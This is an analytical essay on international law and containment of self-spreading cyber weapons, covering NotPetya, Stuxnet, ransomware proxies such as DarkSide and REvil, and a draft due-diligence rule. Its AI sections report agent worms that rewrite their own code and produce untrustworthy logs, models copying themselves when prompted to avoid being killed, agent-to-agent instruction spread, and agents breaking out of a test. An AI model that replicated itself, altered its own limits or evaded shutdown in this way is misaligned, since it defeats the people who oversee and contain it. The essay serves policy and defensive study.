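The attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. On 27 June 2017 they used its update system to deliver NotPetya. The worm spread from each infected computer to others on the same network, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March, but many companies had not yet installed the fix. The code for exploiting the flaw came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it in April. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no way to unlock the disks of victims who paid.

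In Ukraine, NotPetya hit hospitals, banks, airports and government offices, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. It spread to other countries mainly through the private networks of multinational companies, because a computer in a Ukrainian branch could often reach the company's machines elsewhere. At Maersk, the Danish shipping company, the infection reportedly began with one computer in Odesa. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and the worm disrupted 17 of its 76 port terminals.

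The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) counts 65 affected countries. The companies below reported some of the largest losses.

| Company | Business | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its subsidiary TNT Express | Deliveries | $400 million |
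| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez | Food | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $129 million |

Together these six lost about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the total. Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company, also reported an attack that day.

The attackers could have been more selective. The security company ESET found that their hidden access to M.E.Doc gave them each customer's official company number, so they could tell which organisations they had reached. They still released a worm that didn't check whose computer it was on before wrecking it. Nobody outside the operation knows whether they wanted the foreign damage or didn't care about it.

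### Stuxnet's limits

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, also spread by itself but did far less accidental harm. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it. The worm targeted centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and probably destroyed about 1,000 of them. It interfered only with industrial equipment that matched a particular configuration. An infected USB stick would pass it to no more than three computers, and it was programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

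Stuxnet still spread beyond its target. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The American oil company Chevron later said it had found the worm on its network, where it had done no damage. The target check worked well at limiting damage but did little to stop the spread. The cap of three infections applied to each USB stick and did not limit the number of sticks or generations of copies, and Stuxnet could also spread across local networks.

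Containing an operation does not make it lawful. The *Tallinn Manual* records that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force, even though its makers had aimed it carefully.

### The arithmetic of spread

If each copy of a worm makes R new copies on average, one copy leads to Rⁿ copies in generation n. With R = 3, the tenth generation alone has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies.

Growth depends on whether R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, exceeds 1. If R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last, and the expected total, counting the original, is 1/(1 − R). With R = 0.9, the expected total is 10 copies, but if the number of offspring per copy follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation is 30, so some releases would produce a hundred copies or more. With R = 0.5, the expected total and the standard deviation are both 2. A state's promise to keep R only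 slightly below 1 is therefore a weak limit on the number of copies.

Defenders can also lower R. If R is 3 and the worm depends on one flaw, fixing that flaw on more than two-thirds of the vulnerable machines brings R below 1. Patching was less effective against NotPetya, which could use stolen passwords to enter machines that already had Microsoft's fix.

A government that releases a worm has several ways to limit it:

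- **Target checks.** A check that comes before the worm does damage protects bystanders from the damage, as Stuxnet's did. A check that comes before the worm copies itself also limits the spread, because R falls to zero outside the intended network.
- **Hop limits.** These cap the number of generations. With R = 3, a limit of three hops holds the total to 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 copies. But if each copy can reach 30 machines, the same limit allows 27,931. A hop limit would do little inside a large company where one computer can reach thousands.
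- **Expiry dates.** Their value depends on speed. A worm that doubles every three days makes about 1,000 copies in a month, so an expiry date of one week would hold it to a handful. A worm that doubles every hour could make almost 17 million copies in a day if it found enough machines.
- **A stop command.** This works only for copies that can receive it. WannaCry, a worm that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, stopped on any machine that could reach a certain web address. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered the address and halted most of the spread, apparently without knowing that this would happen. Machines that couldn't reach the address stayed at risk.
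- **Human approval.** If a person must approve each new infection, the worm can no longer grow exponentially. Someone who approves 50 targets a day allows at most 50 new copies a day, however many copies already exist.

Human approval is the strictest of these limits and the one states would find hardest to accept. The network at Natanz had no internet connection, so nobody outside could have approved each step there. A check before the software copies itself is the best substitute when its makers know enough to describe the target precisely. An expiry date or stop command is a sensible backup in case the description is wrong.

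Limits on how software spreads also need testing. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* describes the Morris worm of 1988, which infected about a tenth of the computers then on the internet within 24 hours. Its author, graduate student Robert Morris, had made it check whether a machine already had a copy. He feared that administrators would fake the sign of an existing copy, so he made the worm ignore the check one time in seven. That was far too often, and repeated infections brought machines to a halt.

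### What changes when the worm can choose its own route

A conventional worm has a fixed set of methods for spreading, so R falls and stays low once defenders have blocked them. An AI agent can examine each machine and choose a different method, so R may rise again after defenders block one.

A team led by University of Toronto researchers tested this in June 2026. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around a freely downloadable language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. Each machine had at least one known type of weakness.

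On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or about 62 per cent of the network. It reached about five generations on average and seven at most. Twenty new copies over five generations correspond to an R of roughly 1.5, though in such a small network the worm soon runs short of new targets. The worm took about five days to reach half the machines, while NotPetya reportedly took 45 seconds to bring down the network of a large Ukrainian bank.

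The worm's adaptability is more worrying than its speed. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. When given published information about these flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Across the whole experiment, only 44 per cent of break-in attempts succeeded, and most failures were due to mistakes in the model's code. New copies kept retrying the machines that earlier copies had failed to break into, so the failures slowed the worm but didn't stop it.

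The test conditions favoured the attacker. Every machine was vulnerable and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. To save equipment, the main runs also used a shared pool of processors instead of requiring the worm to set up its model on each captured machine. The team tested that step separately, and it succeeded in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, notes that some experts see no reason to panic. The results provide little evidence of how the worm would fare in a well-defended network, but many small hospitals and utilities lack strong defences.

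The worm sometimes changed its own code after a failed attempt, which is the most important finding for a containment rule. Guan and colleagues concluded that they could not trust any limit placed inside the worm, so they enforced every restriction from outside the virtual machines, where it had no access. They also checked the machines directly because they could not rely on the worm's logs. A state that releases such a worm into another country's networks cannot enforce limits from outside in the same way. An expiry date or hop counter in the code would be reliable only if the worm did not change it.

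Operators can keep control of an agent by running its model on their own servers, so that cutting the connection stops the agent. Just Security reports that the attackers in the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 automated 80 to 90 per cent of an operation against roughly thirty targets, but they depended on Anthropic's Claude, and the company could cut them off by closing their accounts. The Toronto worm ran its model on captured machines, so no company could switch it off.

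AI models may eventually be able to spread using only household devices. The Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) estimated in October 2026 that small models were months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them, while some larger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the researchers also split one model across 15 Android TV boxes.

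Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to spread slowly, taking days to double in size, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to attack. At that speed, an expiry date could limit how far the worm spread, if the agent kept to it. Owners rarely update the devices it would infect, so defenders would struggle to fix enough flaws to bring R, the average number of new infections each infected device causes, below 1.

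These experiments measure whether a model can copy itself, and a model that can may never do so unprompted. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes research at Fudan University in Shanghai in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves, but only after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed".

*AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates another kind of spread, in which AI agents pass instructions to one another during routine exchanges. The instructions survive restarts, and the attacker need not act again after the first infection. Each agent reads a message and acts on it, so no program copies itself in the usual sense. A rule limited to self-copying code might miss this, so the definition should also cover instructions that cause an agent to pass them on.

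The best-documented recent worm outside the laboratory, Shai-Hulud, spread in September 2025 through npm, a public library of code that programmers reuse in their own software. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of more than 500 of their packages. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, judged with moderate confidence that its author had used a language model to write part of it, but the worm itself did not reason about its targets.

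### Two reports on autonomous cyber agents

Two reports argue that governments will build agents like these for military use and may lose control of them. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider replication the decisive danger. They point out that a rogue drone eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, but a rogue cyber agent can copy itself onto new machines and restore copies that defenders remove, so defenders might never know whether they had found every copy.

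They give two reasons why states would take this risk. A state could coerce another country by threatening its electricity or water, and a government that fears being cut off or killed could deter an attack with an agent that retaliates automatically. The second use, which they call a cyber "dead hand", appeals particularly to smaller powers without nuclear weapons. It cannot depend on human approval, because the agent is meant to act when nobody is left to give it. Competition would then push states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

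Dubber and Lazar answer two technical objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that computer networks follow published protocols and are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya together did more than $14 billion of damage although neither could adapt. The second is that defenders would notice an AI model's large files moving around. They reply that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from major companies without anyone noticing in time. The Toronto experiment supports the first reply, since the worm spread despite frequent errors, but it doesn't test the second, because nobody was watching for the worm.

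Their recommendations concern defence more than law. Governments should keep such agents away from proxies and prevent leaks like the NSA's, while researchers should think carefully before publishing dangerous models. Utilities should divide their networks into separate parts and keep manual controls and paper backups. These measures would lower R or limit the harm no matter who released the worm, so there is a strong reason to take them even if states agree on a rule.

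IAPS describes a broader class of system, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, which could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous supervision. Extrapolating from past progress, it gives 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents will become feasible. That estimate may be too late, given that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IAPS thinks early versions are unlikely to escape and sustain themselves, because they would have to find computing power, avoid shutdown and stick to their own objectives at the same time. It still wants governments to prepare, because they might not recognise when this changes.

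The containment rule is hard to satisfy, as IAPS's discussion of stop commands shows. The operator must be able to halt the agent, but an enemy who discovers how to do so can halt it too. Contact with the operator also makes the agent easier to trace, so states that want deniability will avoid it. IAPS therefore suggests a separate monitoring program that shuts the agent down when something looks wrong, even if it is unsure. IAPS acknowledges that many of these safeguards are immature or untested, and concludes that states that cannot meet its standards should not use such agents in high-risk operations.

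Neither report supports a complete ban. IAPS expects states to refuse one, as they have refused to ban autonomous weapons in general. It instead proposes that a president or minister approve high-risk operations after a written risk assessment, and that people supervise any agent meant to destroy physical systems and be able to override it immediately. Private contractors could weaken this chain of approval. Just Security notes that the memo setting up a new American programme for cyber operations by private companies does not exclude AI agents. A containment duty would have to specify whether the company or the government controls the stop command.

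### The law on indiscriminate weapons

IHL already has a wartime rule that fits worms well. Article 51(4) of the First Additional Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective, attacks using weapons that cannot be so directed, and attacks using weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A destructive worm that nobody can stop would fall into the third category. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but the ban binds them as customary law.

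Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to check whether international law would prohibit its use. Nayak and colleagues find that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. An agent that rewrites itself would be hard to review. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that systems that can learn during use and alter their own programs almost certainly cannot pass the testing that weapons need. If they are right, an honest review would reject a worm like the one in Toronto.

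Neither article clearly covers peacetime. Article 51(4) applies only to attacks in an armed conflict, and there was none between Iran and Stuxnet's presumed makers in 2010. The NotPetya case is less clear, because Russia was occupying Crimea, but a lawyer would still have to show that wiping computers counts as an "attack", which states dispute, and that the law of that conflict extends to a medicine factory in the United States. States carry out Article 36 reviews in peacetime, since that is when they develop most weapons, but the duty covers only means and methods of warfare, so an intelligence agency can skip the review by calling its worm a spying tool.

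The Merck case shows how awkward it is to draw a line between cyberattacks and acts of war. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers for losses from NotPetya, and some refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against those insurers in 2023, finding that the exclusion didn't cover a cyberattack on a company far from any fighting.

Talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to produce limits on software that spreads by itself. Lundgren and Wood point out that the definition a UN expert group agreed on in 2026 covers only systems capable of attacks that cause loss of life. Most worms destroy data, and any deaths that follow are indirect.

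The proposed containment rule would fill this gap, because it depends only on whether those who release a worm can confine and stop it. NotPetya would have breached the rule regardless of whether Russia was at war or meant to harm anyone outside Ukraine. Each of the 65 countries affected could have complained in its own right. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, and the United States imposed sanctions, but Russia has paid no compensation. The damage inside Ukraine would have fallen mainly under the ban on attacking civilian infrastructure, since a worm that stays in one country can still wipe hospital computers there.

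Autonomous software need not create a gap in responsibility. Nayak and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for what its own organs do, whether a person or a program chose the victim. Responsibility is harder to assign for damage that nobody could foresee, and IAPS suggests that states consider strict liability, under which the state that released the software pays even if it took care. Space law has a precedent in a 1972 convention that makes states liable for damage their space objects cause on the ground, regardless of fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada made a claim, partly under that convention, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

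Nayak and colleagues also propose that states review every autonomous cyber weapon with at least one independent AI specialist on the panel, and send the findings to the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon becoming ready. Few governments would share that much about a secret weapon. More might agree to publish the questions their reviewers ask, including who can stop the software and how this was tested.

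### Objections to a containment rule

Some self-spreading software is meant to help. In 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw both worms used. It generated so much traffic that it disrupted check-in at Air Canada. Defenders can get the same benefit with the consent of the machines' owners, through ordinary updates or by testing their own networks, as Guan and colleagues suggest doing with a version of their worm. The rule would allow this because the software stays where its operator has permission to run it. It would forbid releasing a well-meant worm onto strangers' machines, because such a worm can cause disruption, as Welchia did.

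Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. States won't show one another their code, because a victim who sees it can fix the flaws it exploits. Dubber and Lazar give this as one reason nobody could verify a ban on developing cyber agents. A rule about releasing worms needs less disclosure, since a worm leaves copies of itself on its victims' machines. From such copies, Symantec worked out how Stuxnet checked for its target and when it was set to stop spreading, without its makers' help. Symantec also traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran, because each copy recorded the machines it had passed through.

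An AI worm would leave less useful evidence, because its code would not show what the model was going to do on the next machine and its logs might be false. Investigators could still establish that it had spread to computers with no connection to any plausible target, which is the most important fact under the rule. If a government answers that its agent behaved unpredictably, the rule should treat that as an admission, because a state that couldn't predict where its agent would go could not have confined it.

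Criminals would ignore the rule, as Dubber and Lazar say of any ban, but ordinary criminals did not create the two worst worms of 2017. American prosecutors have charged GRU officers over NotPetya and North Korean government hackers over WannaCry, and both worms used code that the NSA had developed and then lost. Restraint by a few governments, and better protection of their tools, might have prevented most of that $14 billion in damage. This argument will weaken as freely available models improve. The Toronto team used a model that anyone can download, and its worm ran on stolen computing power, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. A criminal group with the right skills could attempt the same without a state's help.

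## Ransomware gangs and the duty not to shelter hackers

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim the key. Many ransomware gangs work from countries whose governments leave them alone as long as their victims are foreign. The proposed rule on proxies would require those governments to act against them. The United States and Russia came close to trying such a rule in 2021, after a gang caused the shutdown of a major American fuel pipeline.

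### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the American East Coast, found a ransom note on a company computer. The attackers had logged in with the leaked password of an old remote-access account. Their ransomware hit only office computers, but the company did not know how far the attackers could reach, so it shut down the pipeline. It stayed shut for five days, and panic buying emptied thousands of petrol stations. Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The US Justice Department later recovered most of the coins, which were worth $2.3 million by June, according to Krebs on Security's *Tag Archives*.

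The FBI blamed DarkSide, a gang that rented its software to other criminals for a share of each ransom. It recruited these affiliates on Russian-language forums, and its software skipped computers set to Russian. On 13 May President Biden said that the United States did not believe the Russian government was involved but had strong reason to believe the attackers lived in Russia, so his complaint against Moscow was that it tolerated criminals.

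### From Geneva to the REvil arrests

Biden met President Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 sectors that should be off limits to attack. The list followed the American government's catalogue of critical infrastructure, which includes energy, water and healthcare but also "commercial facilities" such as hotels and shopping centres. Digital Watch's *Biden* reported that he also said responsible countries must act against ransomware criminals on their territory. S&P Global (2021) reported that Biden asked Putin to imagine criminals in Florida or Maine attacking the pipelines from Russia's oil fields. It also reported that Putin denied his government had any part in the Colonial shutdown, though Biden had not accused it of involvement. According to CyberScoop, the two presidents asked experts to work out what was off limits and to follow up on incidents that began in either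 country.

Sixteen days later, affiliates of REvil, another Russian-speaking gang, attacked up to 1,500 businesses through Kaseya, an American company whose software other firms use to manage their computers. Biden phoned Putin the following week to demand action. The experts kept exchanging information, and on 14 January 2022 Russia's FSB announced that it had detained 14 suspected REvil members at American request. It had searched 25 addresses and seized 426 million roubles, foreign currency and 20 expensive cars. An American official said that one of the detainees was responsible for the Colonial attack, as The Record's *White House* reported. An affiliate can work for several gangs, which would explain why a REvil suspect was linked to a DarkSide attack.

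Russia had by then massed 100,000 troops near Ukraine. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that many experts saw the arrests as an attempt to reduce tensions. An American official quoted in Axios' *U.S. confirms Russia arrested REvil ransomware hackers* (2022) said Washington considered the arrests unrelated to Ukraine, though the official had a reason to keep the two subjects apart. Nobody outside the Kremlin can confirm Russia's motive.

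Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In April a Russian security official said that the United States had closed its cybersecurity channel with Russia, and Russian newspapers soon reported that the REvil case had stalled without American evidence. MSSP Alert reported that the charges concerned the illegal circulation of means of payment. The case came to centre on stolen bank-card data, and Russian courts convicted eight of the men. Four received prison terms of up to six years in 2024. The other four received five years in 2025, but the court released them because they had already spent long enough in custody. Neither country is known to have charged anyone over the Colonial Pipeline attack.

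The arrests suggest that Russia could have acted against the gangs much earlier, although American information probably helped. The cooperation was fragile because Moscow had acted as a favour. When relations collapsed, Washington had no agreed duty to invoke.

### Responsibility through direction or control

Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility makes a state responsible for what private hackers do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

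The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels and helped select their targets. The Court held that even this did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including arming the rebels. In 1999 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court declined to adopt it for state responsibility.

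Article 8 would not have helped in the Colonial case, since Biden said that Moscow was not involved. It might apply to some of the hackers whom Britain sanctioned in July 2026. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* describes a GRU unit that worked with criminals and a company called IMPULS to recruit hackers from universities. It also accuses Russian intelligence agencies of tasking criminals to gather information. Tasking someone means instructing them, so these acts would count as Russia's own if Britain could prove the accusation.

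The same British announcement includes an example of what Article 8 leaves out. Criminals used a program called Lumma Stealer to steal passwords from at least 2,100 British victims in six months, and Russia used stolen passwords of this kind for espionage. Russia is responsible for the espionage, but using passwords that criminals had already stolen does not make the theft attributable to Russia.

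### Responsibility through due diligence

Under due diligence, the victim does not have to prove that the government ran the hackers. The leading case is Corfu Channel. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had warned nobody. The Court said that every state has a duty not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

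Knowledge is harder to establish for hacking, because police can easily miss someone hacking from a laptop, whereas Albanian lookouts could hardly have missed a ship laying mines. The Court did not assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but it let the victim state rely on circumstantial evidence because the other state controls access to the proof. That helps in ransomware cases, where most of the evidence may be in the host country. The wording of UN norm (c) is less helpful, because it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", which strictly speaking only states can commit.

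EU members and the African Union, in common positions published in 2024, treat due diligence as binding in cyberspace. Japan, Norway and Switzerland do too. Britain, New Zealand, the United States and Israel are not convinced that existing law imposes such a duty. The United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript of a debate on 22 July, records continuing disagreement. South Africa concluded that a state must take reasonable steps once it has been notified of harmful activity from its territory. Costa Rica and Albania listed due diligence among the rules that apply. Israel warned against assuming that rules developed for the physical world carry over to cyberspace, and Cuba complained that no basic rules govern states' due diligence there. A group of 33 countries, mostly supporters of the duty, proposed discussing it further, which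 suggests that even they have not agreed on what it requires.

The dispute matters because it affects what a victim state may do. If due diligence is binding, a state that ignores a gang breaks the law, and the victim may take countermeasures such as disabling the gang's servers. If it is only a political commitment, the victim may take only steps that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats. Foreign criminals often rent servers in the United States, so a binding duty would expose the country to many claims, which may explain some of the American reluctance.

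### What states said about proxies in July 2026

The EU told the same UN forum that governments use hackers who are "tolerated by, linked to, or controlled by a State". EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, accuses Russia's security services of hiring companies to research software flaws and develop malware. Control falls under Article 8 and toleration under due diligence. "Linked to" is harder to classify, because a company that sells a flaw to the FSB is linked to the Russian state, but the sale does not make everything the company does an act of Russia.

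According to the United Nations transcript for 20 July, Portugal spoke of criminal networks that operate from places of relative impunity, "whether by design or by omission". Sweden said it expected states to stop malicious actors within their jurisdiction, and asked how responsibility changes with the degree of state support. Switzerland pointed out that attackers often work through rented servers and hijacked household devices in third countries, whose governments may not know this is happening. According to the transcript for 21 July, Pakistan said that states were using private proxy groups, criminal syndicates and spyware vendors, but it named no country.

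Ukraine has accused Russia of letting criminal hackers flourish in occupied Ukrainian territory. A rule against harbouring hackers should bind whichever government actually controls the territory. Otherwise, Ukraine would have a duty to arrest people its police cannot reach.

### A draft rule

A usable rule would turn norm (c)'s phrase "knowingly allow" into steps that outsiders can check. It might read as follows, with deadlines that are only illustrative:

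1. A state must act once it knows that people or machines on its territory are attacking another state's critical infrastructure. Notice from the victim counts as knowledge.
2. The victim sends its notice to a national contact point, with enough evidence for the police to open an inquiry, such as server addresses, times and payment records.
3. The host state replies within 24 hours and acts to stop a continuing attack within 72 hours. If it lacks the means, it asks for help.
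4. The host state investigates in good faith, preserves the evidence and reports to the victim within 30 days.
5. Within six months, the host state charges the suspects with the attack itself, extradites them, or gives its reasons for doing neither.

Relying on notice avoids a general duty to monitor networks, which some governments would use as an excuse for surveillance. It also suits states that merely host a rented server. They would have to disconnect the server and preserve its records, but might have nobody to arrest.

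Small states need the offer of help in the third step. Kiribati told the UN that its three delegates were together responsible for national cybersecurity, incident response and the related legal work. Colombia wanted the duty to apply to every state, regardless of its technological level, with technical cooperation for those that cannot detect misuse of their networks.

Extradition will often be impossible, since Russia's constitution, like many others, forbids handing over citizens. Under the UN Convention against Cybercrime, a state party that refuses to extradite someone only because he is its national must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks. Russia proposed the convention and told the UN in July that 78 countries had signed it, so Moscow would struggle to dismiss the principle as a Western invention.

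The biggest danger is that a government could abuse this duty by accusing an exiled journalist of hacking and demanding his arrest. The draft therefore requires evidence and lets the host state refuse, but a state that shelters real criminals could misuse the same exception. An independent investigator could help tell the two cases apart.

### The draft applied to Colonial

| Step | What happened | Result under the draft |
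|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No public evidence shows that Moscow knew of the attack in advance | No duty before notice |
| Notice | Biden said on 13 May 2021 that Washington had been in direct contact with Moscow about ransomware | The duty begins, if the message included usable evidence |
| Stopping the attack | Colonial had restarted the pipeline on 12 May | Nothing left to stop |
| Investigation | The FSB announced its raids on 14 January 2022 | Seven months late, unless Russia had reported privately |
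| Prosecution or extradition | Russia brought payment charges and extradited nobody | Not met |

The 30-day period for a first report would have ended on 12 June, four days before the Geneva summit. Biden could then have confronted Putin with a missed deadline, and Putin's denial of state involvement would have been irrelevant. Russia might have replied that the notice contained too little evidence. It could also have blamed Washington for the later failure to prosecute, because Washington had closed the channel. The rule should therefore require the victim to keep supplying evidence even when relations break down, perhaps through Interpol.

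The rule might have stopped the attack on Colonial, but only if earlier victims' governments had already sent notices about DarkSide. The gang had been operating since August 2020 and collected about $90 million in ransoms before it closed in May 2021, according to the cryptocurrency analysts Elliptic. A state that had received several notices about the gang would have found it hard to claim ignorance.

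AI makes the early steps more important. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a single criminal had used its Claude Code agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Someone working alone with an agent may leave police far fewer leads than a gang, whose members quarrel, boast and inform on one another. Disconnecting the agent's servers within 72 hours could therefore do more good than a trial a year later.

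### Volunteers in wartime

A government at war might recruit hackers openly. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's digital minister called for volunteers to join an "IT Army". Its Telegram channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. Administrators posted targets two or three times a week, and volunteers flooded them with traffic. The targets included Russian banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services. Pro-Russian groups such as KillNet attacked Ukrainian and Western websites.

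The eight rules that two Red Cross advisers published in 2023 were meant for such volunteers. In short, civilian hackers should:

1. not direct cyberattacks at civilian objects;
2. not use malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian systems indiscriminately;
3. do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians when attacking a military target;
4. not carry out any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities;
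5. not attack anything essential to the population's survival, or anything that could release dangerous forces, such as a dam;
6. not threaten violence in order to terrorise civilians;
7. not incite others to violate IHL;
8. obey these rules even if the enemy does not.

KillNet and the IT Army both told the BBC in October 2023 that they would comply. Almost three years later, the Red Cross told the UN that civilian hackers still too often ignored the limits or did not know them.

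States' duties regarding hackers are clearer in war than in peacetime. Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues, writing for the Red Cross and the Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law, hold that IHL requires every state to exercise due diligence to prevent violations by civilians within its jurisdiction. They recommend that governments avoid using civilians near the fighting where possible. If governments do use them, they should enlist them or at least warn them of the risks. The main risk is that civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a hacker who disrupts an army's communications could lawfully be attacked.

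AI agents make it harder to decide when an act counts as direct participation in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance from 2009, the act must be likely to cause enough harm, be meant to help one side against the other, and cause the harm directly. An act causes harm directly if it does so in one causal step or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. Relaying orders as a member of a drone crew is an integral part of the strike, but building the drone is not.

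Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that a civilian who launches an autonomous agent may satisfy neither version of directness. They describe a volunteer who tells a team of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses at a Russian military supplier, and walks away. The agents spend hours or days choosing machines, writing attack code and adapting to the defences, so the harm does not follow in one step. A mine also does its damage later, but the person who lays it has already decided how it will work. The volunteer is not part of a coordinated human team either, because no other people are involved. By default, the test would therefore treat him like a weapons designer, who keeps his civilian protection.

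Saito and colleagues trace the problem to how much the volunteer decides before launch. They propose five levels:

| Level | What the person specifies | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and each step | Nothing important |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The exact technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
| 4 | A class or range of targets | Which targets within it, and how |
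| 5 | An objective only | Targets, method and execution |

They think the existing test works well at the first two levels, is debatable at the next two and fails at the fifth. They place their volunteer at level 5, but he has named the organisation to attack, which looks more like level 4, where they consider the test still usable. Under the 2009 guidance, an act can also be direct even when its effects are distant in time and place. A court could reasonably find that a man who chooses an enemy organisation and launches an attack on it is taking part in the war.

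The default result would also encourage volunteers to give their agents vaguer orders, because they would keep more protection that way. Vague orders are dangerous to bystanders because they leave the choice of target to the agent. Saito and colleagues suggest that companies hosting AI agents should log how specific each instruction was, but concede that volunteers running agents on their own computers would leave no such record.

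A government that instructed the volunteer to attack is still responsible for the attack under Article 8, even though an AI agent chose the methods.

### American companies as authorised hackers

In August 2026 the United States set up its own programme for private hackers. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum, lets approved American companies spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems. Officials from the justice and homeland security departments must approve each operation in writing, and may not approve any that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or to amount to a use of force. The government can require companies to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they forfeit if they break their contracts. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* finds that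 the memorandum lacks details that will decide whether the programme works.

These companies are proxies under the proposed rule. Unlike in the Russian cases, Washington admits using them. The memorandum states that companies act only on behalf of the federal government and under its supervision. A foreign victim would therefore have little trouble attributing an approved operation to the United States, at least if it could show which company was responsible.

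The definition of a target is more troubling. A group counts as a target unless it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under that government's direction, and officials are to assume that it is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that works partly for the GRU could therefore be a target. Moscow might see an attack on such a gang as an American attack on its intelligence service.

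The programme also fits poorly with the American view that due diligence is not a binding duty. The crimes of a gang independent of the Russian state are not Russian acts, and if Russia also has no binding duty to stop the gang, it has broken no obligation that would justify countermeasures. Washington would then have to argue that disabling a server in Russia breaks no rule. Accepting due diligence as binding would strengthen its legal case whenever a host government had ignored a notice.

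Suppose a company disables a gang's rented server in Romania and cuts off a clinic that uses the same server. Under the draft rule, Romania would notify the United States, which would have to stop the operation and investigate. Both should be easy because the US government supervises the company. The memorandum also requires companies to stop and report when they exceed what officials approved, though its examples of such errors involve only American people and systems. If an AI agent had carried out the operation, investigators would need the tamper-proof logs that Just Security recommends.

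The last step, prosecution or extradition, would fail. American computer crime law exempts authorised law enforcement activity, so the company's staff would probably have committed no offence at home, and Washington would be unlikely to extradite people for work it had approved. The draft therefore needs an alternative that lets a state acknowledge hackers as its own, accept responsibility and pay for the damage. Under the same terms, Russia could either put IMPULS's hackers on trial or acknowledge them and compensate their victims.

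## The Hugging Face break-in and independent investigation

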